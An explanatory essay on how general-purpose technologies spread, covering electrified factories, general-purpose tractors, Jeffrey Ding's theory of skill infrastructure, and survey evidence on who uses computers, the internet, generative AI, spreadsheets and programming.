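The history of electric power in American factories shows why a technology can arrive decades before it has much effect. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, used this history to address a puzzle of the time: companies had bought computers for years without any visible rise in national productivity. Public generating stations, which used dynamos to turn motion into electric current, opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920.

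Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how steam-powered factories drove their machines. The main shaft ran under the ceiling, with belts down to the machines and up through holes to the floors above. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine on the line. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep the machines near the engine, and these buildings needed heavy frames to hold up the shafts.

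The first factories to use electric power mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but power was at most a few per cent of the cost of making most goods, so even a large saving on power reduced total costs only slightly.

Factories next adopted group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a group of machines. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and a fault stopped only one group. Group drive suited existing buildings, and many engineers thought it was the best arrangement because one medium-sized motor cost less than a dozen small ones.

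With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so factories no longer needed the shafts or the old kind of building. A factory could be a light, single-storey structure that spread over cheap land. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and change it later without moving any shafts. Removing the belts also made room for overhead cranes and roof windows. The increase in output was worth far more than the fuel saved. Devine quotes an engineer who wrote in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

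Most owners still had good reasons to wait. A brick mill with shafts and belts could run profitably for decades, and its owner would have had to scrap it to get the full benefit of unit drive. David notes that the industries that electrified early tended to be growing fast and building new plants anyway. Electricity also became cheaper relative to other costs in the 1910s, as regional power companies expanded. And someone had to work out how to design the new factories, a large-scale example of co-invention.

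Productivity in American manufacturing then grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David estimated that the growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that acceleration. Companies that built new plants also changed their management, their machine tools and much else, so the motors may have contributed less than this. But the timing fits the engineering account well, because the surge came when unit drive and new buildings were spreading, about 40 years after the first power stations.

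Most workers did not have to learn much about electricity for this to happen. A lathe operator needed to know how to switch the machine on, while engineers and architects did the difficult work.

### More users or more uses

Adoption can also stall because the technology does only part of the job. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) distinguishes how many people use a technology from how many tasks it can do. It traces the farm tractor in the American Midwest, where the two grew at different times.

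The first widely successful tractor was the Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917. It could pull a plough or a grain harvester, but it sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so a farmer who used it to weed between rows of growing corn would have crushed the crop. According to a 1922 study that Gross cites, tractors of this type could do 77 per cent of the field work for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops such as corn. Weeding and other jobs in the corn still took four to six horses. Since five or six horses could run the whole farm, a corn farmer who bought a tractor would have had to keep nearly all of them.

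The remedy was a general-purpose tractor, which International Harvester, a rival of Ford, started developing around 1919. Its executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it continued only because the company's president had set money aside. The Farmall, released in 1925, stood high enough to clear the crop and had wheels that a farmer could adjust to fit the rows. Other manufacturers soon copied it. Fixed-wheel models made up 96 per cent of the four main manufacturers' tractor output from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85 per cent from 1933 to 1940.

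Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth in the share of farms with a tractor. The amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. Tractor ages in 1940 support the same explanation. Farms with tractors in wheat counties were much more likely to have one made before 1930, while those in corn counties were much more likely to have one made after 1935.

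In the 1930s, farmers also received government relief, new varieties of corn spread, and drought ruined land on the plains. The difference between wheat and corn counties remained after Gross controlled for these changes and for farm size, debt and distance from dealers. A shortage of credit is unlikely to explain the delay, because around 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930 and only about 25 per cent had a tractor. The mechanical corn harvester, which needed a tractor, came too late to explain much. In Iowa, 55 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1940 and at most about 10 per cent had a corn harvester.

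Gross calculates that if tractors had spread as fast in the corn counties as in the wheat counties, the share of Midwestern farms with one would have been about a quarter higher in 1930. The labour saved would have equalled a tenth of the region's farm jobs. Adoption in the corn counties was limited mainly because tractors like the Fordson could not weed corn, a problem that neither lessons nor loans would have solved.

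The tractor's many uses made wide adoption possible, but wages and the way people held land also affected how quickly farmers adopted it. In the 1940s the machine changed little, but ownership in the Midwest rose from 44 to 71 per cent of farms. The largest increases were in places that grew mainly hay, probably because the war had drawn workers away from farms. In the South, where tenants worked much of the land for a share of the crop, fewer than 5 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1940.

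### Jeffrey Ding and the supply of engineers

Factory owners needed engineers who could fit electric power to their work, and some countries trained many more of them than others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on this difference in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which grew out of a doctoral thesis (Ding, 2021). In the thesis, Ding argues against the standard account, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in "leading sectors" and collecting monopoly profits from them. These sectors are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

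Ding argues instead that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whether or not it made the original inventions. This requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses, professions and standards that increase the number of people who can apply the technology. If Ding is right, the gains should come after decades, in many industries, and depend on many ordinary engineers, whereas if leading sectors matter most, the gains should come early, in a few industries, and depend on a few outstanding scientists.

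**Britain and mechanization.** In the first of Ding's three cases, the Industrial Revolution, Britain's advantage came more from the spread of machinery through many trades than from dominance of any one industry. France had excellent scientists and trained a small elite of engineers in state schools, but Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could build and adapt machines, and associations that put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Ding counts the mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working people, as part of this skill infrastructure. But the London institute opened in 1823, when British industry had been mechanizing for half a century, so demand from industry may have created the institutes as much as the institutes helped industry.

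**The United States and machine tools.** The second case covers the decades around 1900, when the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, and to their spread from one industry to the next. Broad, practical institutions supported that spread. A federal law of 1862 gave the states land to pay for colleges teaching agriculture and "the mechanic arts". Mechanical engineers formed a national society in 1880, and standard screw threads let a bolt from one workshop fit a nut from another.

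Germany led the chemical industry, one of the most important new industries of the period. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities trained the best research chemists. Yet American industry as a whole was more productive. Ding attributes this to Americans being better at applying basic chemical processes across many industries.

How each country organized the profession helps explain this. In a German dye company, a research chemist worked out the reaction for a product, and a mechanical engineer then built equipment for that product. American universities combined the two jobs in a new subject, chemical engineering. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a degree course in 1888, and in 1915 the consultant Arthur D. Little proposed organizing the subject around "unit operations" such as heating, filtering, drying and distilling. Makers of sugar,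 paper, soap and petrol all use these operations, so an engineer who had learned to design a still could move between industries more easily than a specialist in a particular dye.

**The United States, Japan and computers.** Japan did not overtake the United States, although its companies led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s and the leading-sector account implied that it would. Ding argues that computers spread more widely through the American economy, especially in services, because American universities had set up computer science as a separate subject and trained many more software engineers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), consider this strong support for Ding's theory because the rival theory's prediction failed.

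### How far three cases can take the argument

Germany and Japan are strong evidence against the simple leading-sector account. Both dominated important new industries, but neither became the world's most productive economy. It is harder to show that skill infrastructure made the difference. The United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap land and plentiful coal and oil, and its income per head was already above Germany's in 1870. With three cases and at least as many plausible causes, we cannot tell which causes mattered by comparing outcomes.

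David Kang makes a similar objection about Japan in the review by Drezner and colleagues. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the size of the American economy. Kang also blames complacency and a lack of reform for Japan's growth of less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that the theory is about productivity as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger whose GDP per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s. This answers the point about population fairly well, but it does not rule out the other causes of Japan's slow growth.

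Wei and Solingen also ask which institutions count as good skill infrastructure before the results are known. Ding accepts that the book does not specify this, but says that the institutions have kept the same function, broadening engineering knowledge, as their form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. This is a reasonable account of the history, but if we recognize good institutions only by the fact that the technology spread, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. A fair test would count engineers or courses at an early date and then see whether the countries with more of them pulled ahead. Ding partly does this in a statistical chapter that compares software engineering education and the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

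Daniel Drezner worries that it may take decades to find out which technologies are general-purpose. Ding treats artificial intelligence as the next general-purpose technology and concludes that the United States is better placed than China to train the people who will apply it. A government that acts on this conclusion has to bet that AI is in fact general-purpose.

Ding's book asks how technology gave Britain an economic lead, if technology was the main cause. Some readers have assumed a broader claim, but Ding said in a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade policy institute in Brussels, that the book does not fully explain Britain's rise. The case histories make a wide supply of engineers a plausible part of the answer to the book's question. Comin and Hobijn's finding that schooling mattered for electricity and computers is consistent with this, although their figures count pupils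 and graduates of every kind, not engineers specifically.

### Individual skill in national figures

In Ding's cases, engineers were more numerous than a scientific elite but still a small part of the workforce. A country can therefore have good skill infrastructure without most people being able to use the technology.

National records are not enough to determine how common a skill is. Two countries could each have 50 computers for every 100 office workers. In one, everyone with a computer writes their own spreadsheet formulas. In the other, two specialists write all the formulas and the rest type in figures. The two countries' output might also be the same.

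Ownership can be misleading even for a single machine. Gross mentions that some farmers shared a tractor and others hired a neighbour to do the work with one. The farm census would record a farm that hired a neighbour as having no tractor, although a tractor ploughed its fields. For farms that owned one, the census did not record whether the farmer, a son or a hired hand could drive it, or who could repair it. Figures on degrees and courses measure skill more closely, but they leave out people who learned at work and include graduates who have forgotten what they studied.

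## Surveys of who uses a new technology: computers, the internet and generative AI

We can learn more about individual users from population surveys than from a farm census, because interviewers ask people what they use and record their age, sex, education and job. The answers are most useful when we compare technologies at a similar stage of adoption. By 2025 most Europeans had used the internet for years, while only about a third had used generative AI in the previous three months, so comparing the two in that year would mostly show that the internet is older.

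### Computers in American workplaces

The US Census Bureau first asked workers in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job, and about 25 per cent said yes. The National Center for Education Statistics gives later figures in *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2007).

| Share of US workers using a computer at work (per cent) | 1993 | 1997 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
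| All workers | 45.8 | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| Did not finish high school | 10.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| High school only | 34.2 | 36.4 | 40.4 |
| Bachelor's degree | 68.8 | 73.9 | 82.0 |
| Men | 40.3 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Women | 52.4 | 56.5 | 62.5 |

Computer use at work was growing slowly by this stage. Twenty-two years after the first IBM personal computer, 44 per cent of workers still did not use a computer at work. The gap in use between workers with a bachelor's degree and those with only a high school education grew from 35 to 42 percentage points.

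People's jobs explain much of this. In 2003, 81 per cent of managers and business staff used a computer at work, compared with 28 per cent of service workers and 19 per cent of construction workers. Jobs probably also explain why women were more likely than men to use one. Among workers with only a high school education, 51 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men used a computer, most likely because more of the women worked in offices. Among those with a bachelor's degree, the rates for men and women were almost equal. A bricklayer had little use for a computer on site, which limited how many people in such jobs would use one, even among those who could have learned.

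### Counting from the launch

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the Census Bureau's question almost word for word, with "Generative AI" in place of "a computer". They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They compared technologies by the number of years since the first mass-market product, counting from the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

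Generative AI spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. About 27 per cent of workers used AI after two years, while 25 per cent used a computer after three. AI spread much faster outside work, where 34 per cent of adults used it after two years, compared with only 5 per cent who used a computer at home after three. Overall, about 40 per cent of adults used AI after two years, roughly twice the share who used the internet at that point in its spread.

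Price is one likely reason generative AI spread faster than the computer and the internet. A home computer was expensive in 1984, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, whereas ChatGPT had a free version. The faster spread of AI therefore doesn't prove that people found it more useful. The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Several popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the computer's spread look even slower.

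The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives a higher figure for overall use in late 2024, 45 per cent, and concludes that AI spread faster than the computer at work as well. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a later survey round, in which 54.6 per cent of adults used generative AI, ten points more than a year earlier. The share was still rising in 2026, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. In early 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's release, 43 per cent of Americans used AI at work, whereas computers took about twelve years to reach 46 per cent.

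### Matching countries by level of use

Comparing technologies by years since launch mixes up how fast they spread with how evenly they spread. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, used the European Union's household survey to separate the two. The survey covers people aged 16 to 74 and asks whether they used the internet and generative AI in the last three months. For each country, Watanabe looked for the year when internet use was closest to the share of people who used generative AI in 2025, allowing a difference of at most five percentage points.

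In Spain, for example, 37.9 per cent of people used AI in 2025 and 36.6 per cent had used the internet in 2003. Watanabe then compared people who had completed higher education with those who had finished lower secondary school at most. In the first group, 51 per cent used AI, compared with 20 per cent in the second, a gap of 30 points before rounding. For the internet, the figures were 71 and 15 per cent, a gap of 56 points.

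Sixteen of the 35 countries had a matching year. The median gap for AI was 28.6 points, about half the internet's 56.4, and the AI gap was smaller in every country except North Macedonia, where the two were nearly equal. Ratios give weaker evidence of a smaller gap for AI. Highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet. The ratio was smaller for AI in 13 of the 16 countries, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Watanabe removed five countries whose match was the first year of internet data.

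Arriving after the internet, when more people are used to computers, does not seem to be enough to give a technology a smaller education gap. Watanabe tested this by making the same comparison for internet banking in 15 countries. Its gap in percentage points was about the same as the internet's, and its ratio was larger in 12 of the countries. Internet banking is only one technology, however, so the result is not conclusive.

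The size of the improvement is less certain, because Europeans now have more education than they did in the early 2000s. Suppose 80 per cent of highly educated people use a technology and 30 per cent of everyone else does. Overall use is 40 per cent if a fifth of the population is highly educated, but 50 per cent if two-fifths are. Two countries with the same overall rate can therefore have different rates within each group. When Watanabe allowed for this in two ways, the gap in AI use was only 10 to 12 points smaller than the gap in internet use, instead of about 28. Only seven or eight countries could be matched in these checks.

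Students also make comparisons by education harder to interpret, because they count as less educated until they finish a higher qualification. In Latvia, 42 per cent of the least educated group used AI, compared with 33 per cent of the whole population. But when Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54, the percentage-point gap between education groups was still smaller for AI in all 12 countries with matching data.

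Most countries where the internet spread early, such as Germany and Sweden, are not among the 16 because use there was already too high when the survey began. Watanabe also warns that the results do not cover skill or depth of use.

American workplaces do not show the same improvement. In 1984, 20 per cent of workers without a bachelor's degree used a computer at work, compared with about 42 per cent of those with one. For generative AI in 2024, the figures were 18 per cent without a degree, 36 per cent with a bachelor's and 41 per cent with a graduate degree.

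A later pair of surveys also suggests that AI use at work is no more equal across education levels than computer use was. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey from the summer of 2026 in which 45 per cent of American workers used AI for work at least monthly, including 74 per cent of those with a graduate degree and 30 per cent of high school graduates. In 1993, when 46 per cent of workers used a computer, the NCES figures were 71 per cent for those with a master's degree and 34 per cent for those with only a high school education. The surveys used different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

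These results may be compatible. Getting online in 2003 often meant buying equipment and a subscription, and most people who try a chatbot today already have both. At work, use depends on the job. The jobs that suit AI employ many graduates, as the jobs that suited computers did.

### Widespread but shallow use

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did regularly and which of those they used AI for. Workers used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it.

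The four economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow", though their measure shows only what share of the people who do a task, such as writing reports, use AI for it, not how much of the task AI does. The pattern still matters for theories of adoption because two people who do nearly the same work should have a similar amount to gain from the tool. If only one of them uses it, the reason may be the effort of learning, the employer's rules or a mistaken belief. They may also differ in how often they do the task.

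Time saved is a better guide to depth of use, and it varies widely among workers. The Northeastern survey covered 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers. Lazer and colleagues report that 33 per cent of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for more than half of the hours saved.

Among workers with a graduate degree, 59 per cent saved at least an hour a week by using AI, compared with 20 per cent of high school graduates. Most of this gap came from whether people used AI at all. Among monthly users, the shares were closer, at about 80 and 67 per cent. If 74 per cent of high school graduates used AI and 67 per cent of those users saved an hour, the share saving an hour would rise from 20 to 49 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, because people who have not taken up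 AI may have less to gain from it.

Workers estimated all these hours themselves, and it is hard to know how long a job would have taken without AI. The Northeastern sample also came from online panels rather than a random sample of the population. About a fifth of its monthly users said they saved at least eight hours a week. In a survey of the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026, only 17 per cent of users said they saved at least four. The surveys' different dates may explain part of the gap, but the total hours saved remain uncertain.

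The evidence for the unevenness is stronger. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh asked 5,512 Korean workers in 2025 how AI had changed the time they spent on each task. About half of those who had used it in the previous week saved almost no time. A few cut their working time by more than 20 per cent, and some took longer.

### Sex, age and occupation

In 1984, women were more likely than men to use computers at work (30 per cent compared with 22 per cent), largely because so many women were secretaries. In 2024, men were more likely than women to use generative AI (29 per cent compared with 24 per cent).

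Among European workers, men use AI more than women even when they do similar jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, in which 13.8 per cent of men and 9.7 per cent of women used AI. A gap of 4 points remained between men and women with similar education, occupations, tasks and workplaces. The gap was largest, at 7.5 points, in the fifth of jobs where AI could help with the most tasks, and there was no clear gap in the fifth where AI could help with the fewest.

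The gap may be closing. In the seven-country survey of 2025 and 2026, men still led by an average of 4 points, but about a third of workers now used AI, so the gap was much smaller in proportion. Men had no lead in Germany.

One proposed explanation for why women use generative AI less than men is that they worry more about its effects on society. In British surveys of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024, 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women used it for personal purposes at least weekly (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*). The gap was wider among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. However, each person answered the questions about worry and use at the same time, so it could instead be that using AI makes people worry less.

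Older workers are less likely to use AI, as they were with computers. In the United States in 2024, around 30 per cent of workers under 50 used AI, compared with 17.5 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, an American polling organisation, describes the age gap as narrowing. Computer use among workers aged 60 or over rose from 27 to 48 per cent between 1993 and 2003. Some of that rise came from people who already used computers in their fifties and then turned 60, so it doesn't show how many people learned late in life.

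AI use differs more between jobs than between men and women. Henseke found that 1.5 per cent of workers used it in the fifth of jobs least suited to AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the fifth best suited to it. But when Bick and colleagues tested several published scores that predict which occupations AI will affect, the scores explained only between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in actual use. Clerical workers, who took to computers early, use AI less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may hold them back. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs tend to use AI more than predicted.

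### Why Americans use AI at work more than Europeans

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in income and internet access could explain much of that range. They explain less of the difference in use between the United States and western Europe, where people can buy the same products at similar prices.

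For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed generative AI use in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used it for their job, compared with an average of 32 per cent in the European countries. The European figures ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain. Americans spent 5.2 per cent of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

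The economists first asked how much of the gap came from the kinds of people and jobs in each country. Their method splits the gap in two:

gap in use = (difference in workforce × American pattern of use) + remainder

In the United States, 53 per cent of workers in workplaces with more than 250 employees use AI, but only 26 per cent in those with fewer than ten. If a European country has 10 percentage points more of its workforce in the smallest workplaces and 10 points less in the largest, the method attributes 2.7 points of its gap with the United States to workplace size. Education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size together accounted for 6.1 points of the average gap of 10.9. They accounted for all of Sweden's gap and none of Britain's.

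When the economists included workers' reports of whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, their calculation accounted for nearly all of the gap in five of the six countries and two-thirds of it in Britain. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 per cent of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 per cent of those who were not encouraged.

Management practices may explain why some firms encourage AI use more than others. The survey asked whether pay and promotion depended on performance and whether someone dealt with poor work. Workers whose firms scored higher on these questions used AI more, but the link disappeared once the economists accounted for encouragement, tools and training. These firms therefore seem to raise AI use mainly by encouraging it and paying for tools and training, and less by rewarding results and leaving workers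 to find the tools themselves.

Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research, says that management practices drove most of the difference between the United States and Europe. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the paper itself says its findings are correlations. Firms have more reason to encourage AI use where AI is useful, and keen users may be more likely to notice or remember the encouragement. A manager may also start promoting AI after seeing that half the office already uses it. A company could measure the effect of encouragement by giving it to randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest.

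The evidence on training is also mixed. In the seven-country survey, workers with AI training were no more likely to use AI than other workers once the economists controlled for encouragement and tools. But Lazer and colleagues found that 83 per cent of users with formal employer training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of other users. Training might do more to increase how much users gain from AI than how many people use it, or employers might train the people with the most to gain.

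A country's use of older technology matters as well. Henseke found that workers in jobs suited to AI were much more likely to use it in countries where more people worked at a computer for most of the day. After allowing for this computer use, output per worker made no difference. In Comin and Hobijn's historical records, countries likewise used a technology more if they had used the preceding one heavily.

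### Why headline rates disagree

Estimates of how many people use AI can differ widely even when they are all correct. In Suh and Oh's survey alone, the rate ranges from 37.4 to 63.5 per cent depending on what counts as use.

| Source | Who and when | What counts as use | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, 2025 | Ever, for any purpose | 63.5 |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, 2025 | Ever, for work | 51.8 |
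| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, 2025 | For work, in the last week | 37.4 |
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18 to 64, 2025 | For any purpose | 54.6 |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers, early 2026 | For work | 43 |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers, summer 2026 | For work, at least monthly | 45 |
| Henseke | Workers in 35 European countries, 2024 | At work | 12 |

The reported rate of use depends as much on the population counted as on the period. According to the European Union's household survey, 32.7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, and 46.1 per cent of those users, or about 15 per cent of the whole age group, used it for work. The rate among workers is higher because the whole group includes students, pensioners and others without a job.

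Surveys of firms give even lower figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. A count of firms gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with thousands, and some workers use AI without telling their employer. Until November 2025, the American survey also covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", which excludes uses such as marketing. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some business purpose as use it for production.

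The way researchers recruit participants can also affect the results. The seven-country survey recruited people online, and its rates of AI use at work were about 10 percentage points higher than the official household survey's in Germany and 12 points higher in Italy. People who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. This does not seem to be a large problem in the United States, where Bick and colleagues found that 29 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The figure was 27 per cent some months earlier in a survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access.

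Survey figures can also go out of date within months. The share of Americans who said they never used AI at work fell from 58 per cent in April 2025 to 45 per cent in November, according to NORC. People can report only the use they notice, so someone who reads an AI-written summary above their search results may honestly answer that they have never used AI.

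## What people can do with computers: word processors, spreadsheets and programming

Some surveys ask computer users what they do with their computers. In offices, spreadsheets are almost as common as word processors, contrary to the usual account that nearly everyone learned word processing and only a minority learned spreadsheets. Spreadsheet use falls well behind word processing mainly among people without a job. Only a minority of almost every group uses the advanced functions of spreadsheets.

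### Four sets of figures side by side

For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Type of computer activity at work by selected characteristics, October 2003*, interviewers asked Americans who used a computer at their main job whether they did each of six things with it. INE's 2025 survey covers the previous three months and includes everyone in Spain aged 16 to 74, with or without a computer. Eurostat's figures for girls in the European Union cover a similar period but leave out anyone who had not used the internet. The Russian figures come from *Share of population with PC skills by the type of settlement, 2018*, a table in *Main directions of popularization of electronic state and municipal services* (2020), an article from Kazan State Agrarian University.

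| Percentage who used each tool | Year | Word processor | Spreadsheet | Advanced spreadsheet functions | Programming | Spreadsheet users per 100 word-processor users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who used a computer at work | 2003 | 67.6 | 64.2 (includes databases) | – | 16.4 | 95 |
| Spain, everyone aged 16 to 74 | 2025 | 49.3 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 8.9 | 83 |
| Spain, non-manual workers | 2025 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 32.6 | 11.8 | 91 |
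| Spain, manual workers | 2025 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 82 |
| Spain, pensioners | 2025 | 23.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 65 |
| Spain, unemployed people | 2025 | 40.0 | 24.3 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 61 |
| Spain, people who keep house | 2025 | 16.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 46 |
| EU girls aged 16 to 19 who use the internet | 2025 | 75.2 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 69 |
| Russia, population of cities | 2018 | 45.3 | 23.6 | – | 1.3 | 52 |
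| Russia, population of villages | 2018 | 28.4 | 12.3 | – | 0.5 | 43 |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because some rows include people who never use a computer and others leave them out. The American row, for example, leaves out the 44.5 per cent of workers who did not use a computer at work. As shares of all American workers, the figures would be about 37 per cent for word processing, 36 per cent for spreadsheets or databases and 9 per cent for programming. The last column avoids most of this problem because both of its figures come from the same group.

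### Nearly level in offices

The American ratio of 95 slightly overstates how common spreadsheets were. Interviewers asked a single question about "spreadsheets or databases", so a receptionist who looked up customers in a database would have said yes without ever opening a spreadsheet. This may explain why, among computer users who had not finished high school, more used spreadsheets or databases (45.0 per cent) than a word processor (43.7 per cent). Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, 80.3 per cent used a word processor and 73.1 per cent used spreadsheets or databases.

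Spain's survey has a separate question about spreadsheets, and their use was still close to that of word processors. Among non-manual workers, most of whom probably work in offices, there were 91 spreadsheet users for every 100 word-processor users, a gap of 6 percentage points. Most of these workers used spreadsheets, but the share who used the advanced functions was 29 points lower than the share who used spreadsheets at all.

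Among the European girls, spreadsheet use was 23 percentage points lower than word-processor use, and use of advanced spreadsheet functions was another 28 points lower. Most girls that age are at school, where they probably write essays more often than they make budgets.

The survey's wording can also exaggerate the gap. If interviewers ask people to name their strongest computer skill, someone who is good at both programs but slightly better at word processing counts only as a word-processor user. Ratios from such questions are a poor measure of how many people can use a spreadsheet.

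### Outside work

The ratio in Spain drops to 61 among unemployed people and 46 among people who keep house. These groups may have less need for spreadsheets. Someone looking for a job has to write a CV but doesn't have to keep a department's accounts. A household can use a spreadsheet for its budget, but a bank's app or a sheet of paper is often enough. This fits the theory that people learn a tool when they do the task it's for often enough to make learning it worthwhile.

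Another explanation is that people who cannot use spreadsheets are less likely to get or keep an office job. Pensioners may also have retired before their employers bought spreadsheet software, or have used it for years and then stopped. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because it records each person only once. A survey that followed the same people into and out of work could separate them better. If spreadsheet use depends on need, it should rise within months of people starting an office job and fall after they leave.

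Manual workers are a partial exception. Far fewer of them use either program, but their ratio of 82 is close to the figure for the whole population. Manual workers who use a computer may use it for tasks such as stock lists and timesheets, where a spreadsheet is at least as useful as a word processor.

### Who uses the advanced functions

INE also breaks down its figures by whether people work in information and communication technology (ICT), but the English labels for the two groups appear to be swapped. The table lists 20.6 million "ICT workers", of whom 7.7 per cent had programmed, and 764,442 "other workers", of whom 61.4 per cent had. The two groups add up to exactly the number of employed people in Spain, so the labels would mean that 96 per cent of the country's workers were in ICT.

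On that reading, 64.5 per cent of ICT workers had used advanced spreadsheet functions in the previous three months. No other group in the breakdowns by education, employment, occupation or income reached half. Even among people with a doctorate, the figure was only 39.2 per cent.

The gap between education groups is wider for spreadsheets than for word processors, and widest for advanced spreadsheet functions. People with a master's degree or similar were 2.8 times as likely to have used a word processor as those who had finished only lower secondary school (77.9 per cent compared with 27.6). They were 3.3 times as likely to have used a spreadsheet and 4.8 times as likely to have used its advanced functions (36.9 per cent compared with 7.7). The gap is partly due to age, since older Spaniards tend to have less schooling and many retired before computers were common at work.

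The gap between word-processor and spreadsheet use varies with the type of education. People with advanced vocational training had 91 spreadsheet users for every 100 word-processor users, compared with 82 for those with a first university degree, although a larger share of the graduates used each program. This is probably because many vocational courses prepare students for administrative or technical jobs, which involve tables of figures, while many degrees mainly require essays.

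Young people who grew up with computers do not seem to be much better than others at using advanced spreadsheet functions. Eurostat reports that girls aged 16 to 19 were 28.5 percentage points ahead of the general population at making files that combine text, pictures, tables or sound, but only 0.4 points ahead in advanced spreadsheet use. Some of them will start using those functions when a job requires it. But if unfamiliarity with computers were the main obstacle, the girls should have had a larger lead in spreadsheet use.

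There is little sign that use of the advanced functions is growing. In Spain, the share of people using them was 21.2 per cent in an earlier round of the survey and 19.8 per cent in 2025. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Spain's next figures may look different because generative AI can now write formulas on request. In 2025, INE already found almost as many users of generative AI as of spreadsheets.

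### Who programs

Programming is rarer than advanced spreadsheet use in every group for which the table gives both figures, but people outside the profession also program. By the corrected Spanish figures, about 470,000 ICT workers and 1.6 million people in other occupations had written code in the previous three months. More than three-quarters of the employed people who programmed therefore worked outside ICT. Many of them are presumably end-user programmers, such as engineers or researchers who write short programs to analyse their own data.

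In Spain, 21.1 per cent of students programmed, a higher share than in most other groups, compared with 9.6 per cent of employed people. This could mean that a new generation will program more than its parents. It could also mean that people write code for a course and stop afterwards. We would need to know how many of today's workers programmed as students to tell which is right.

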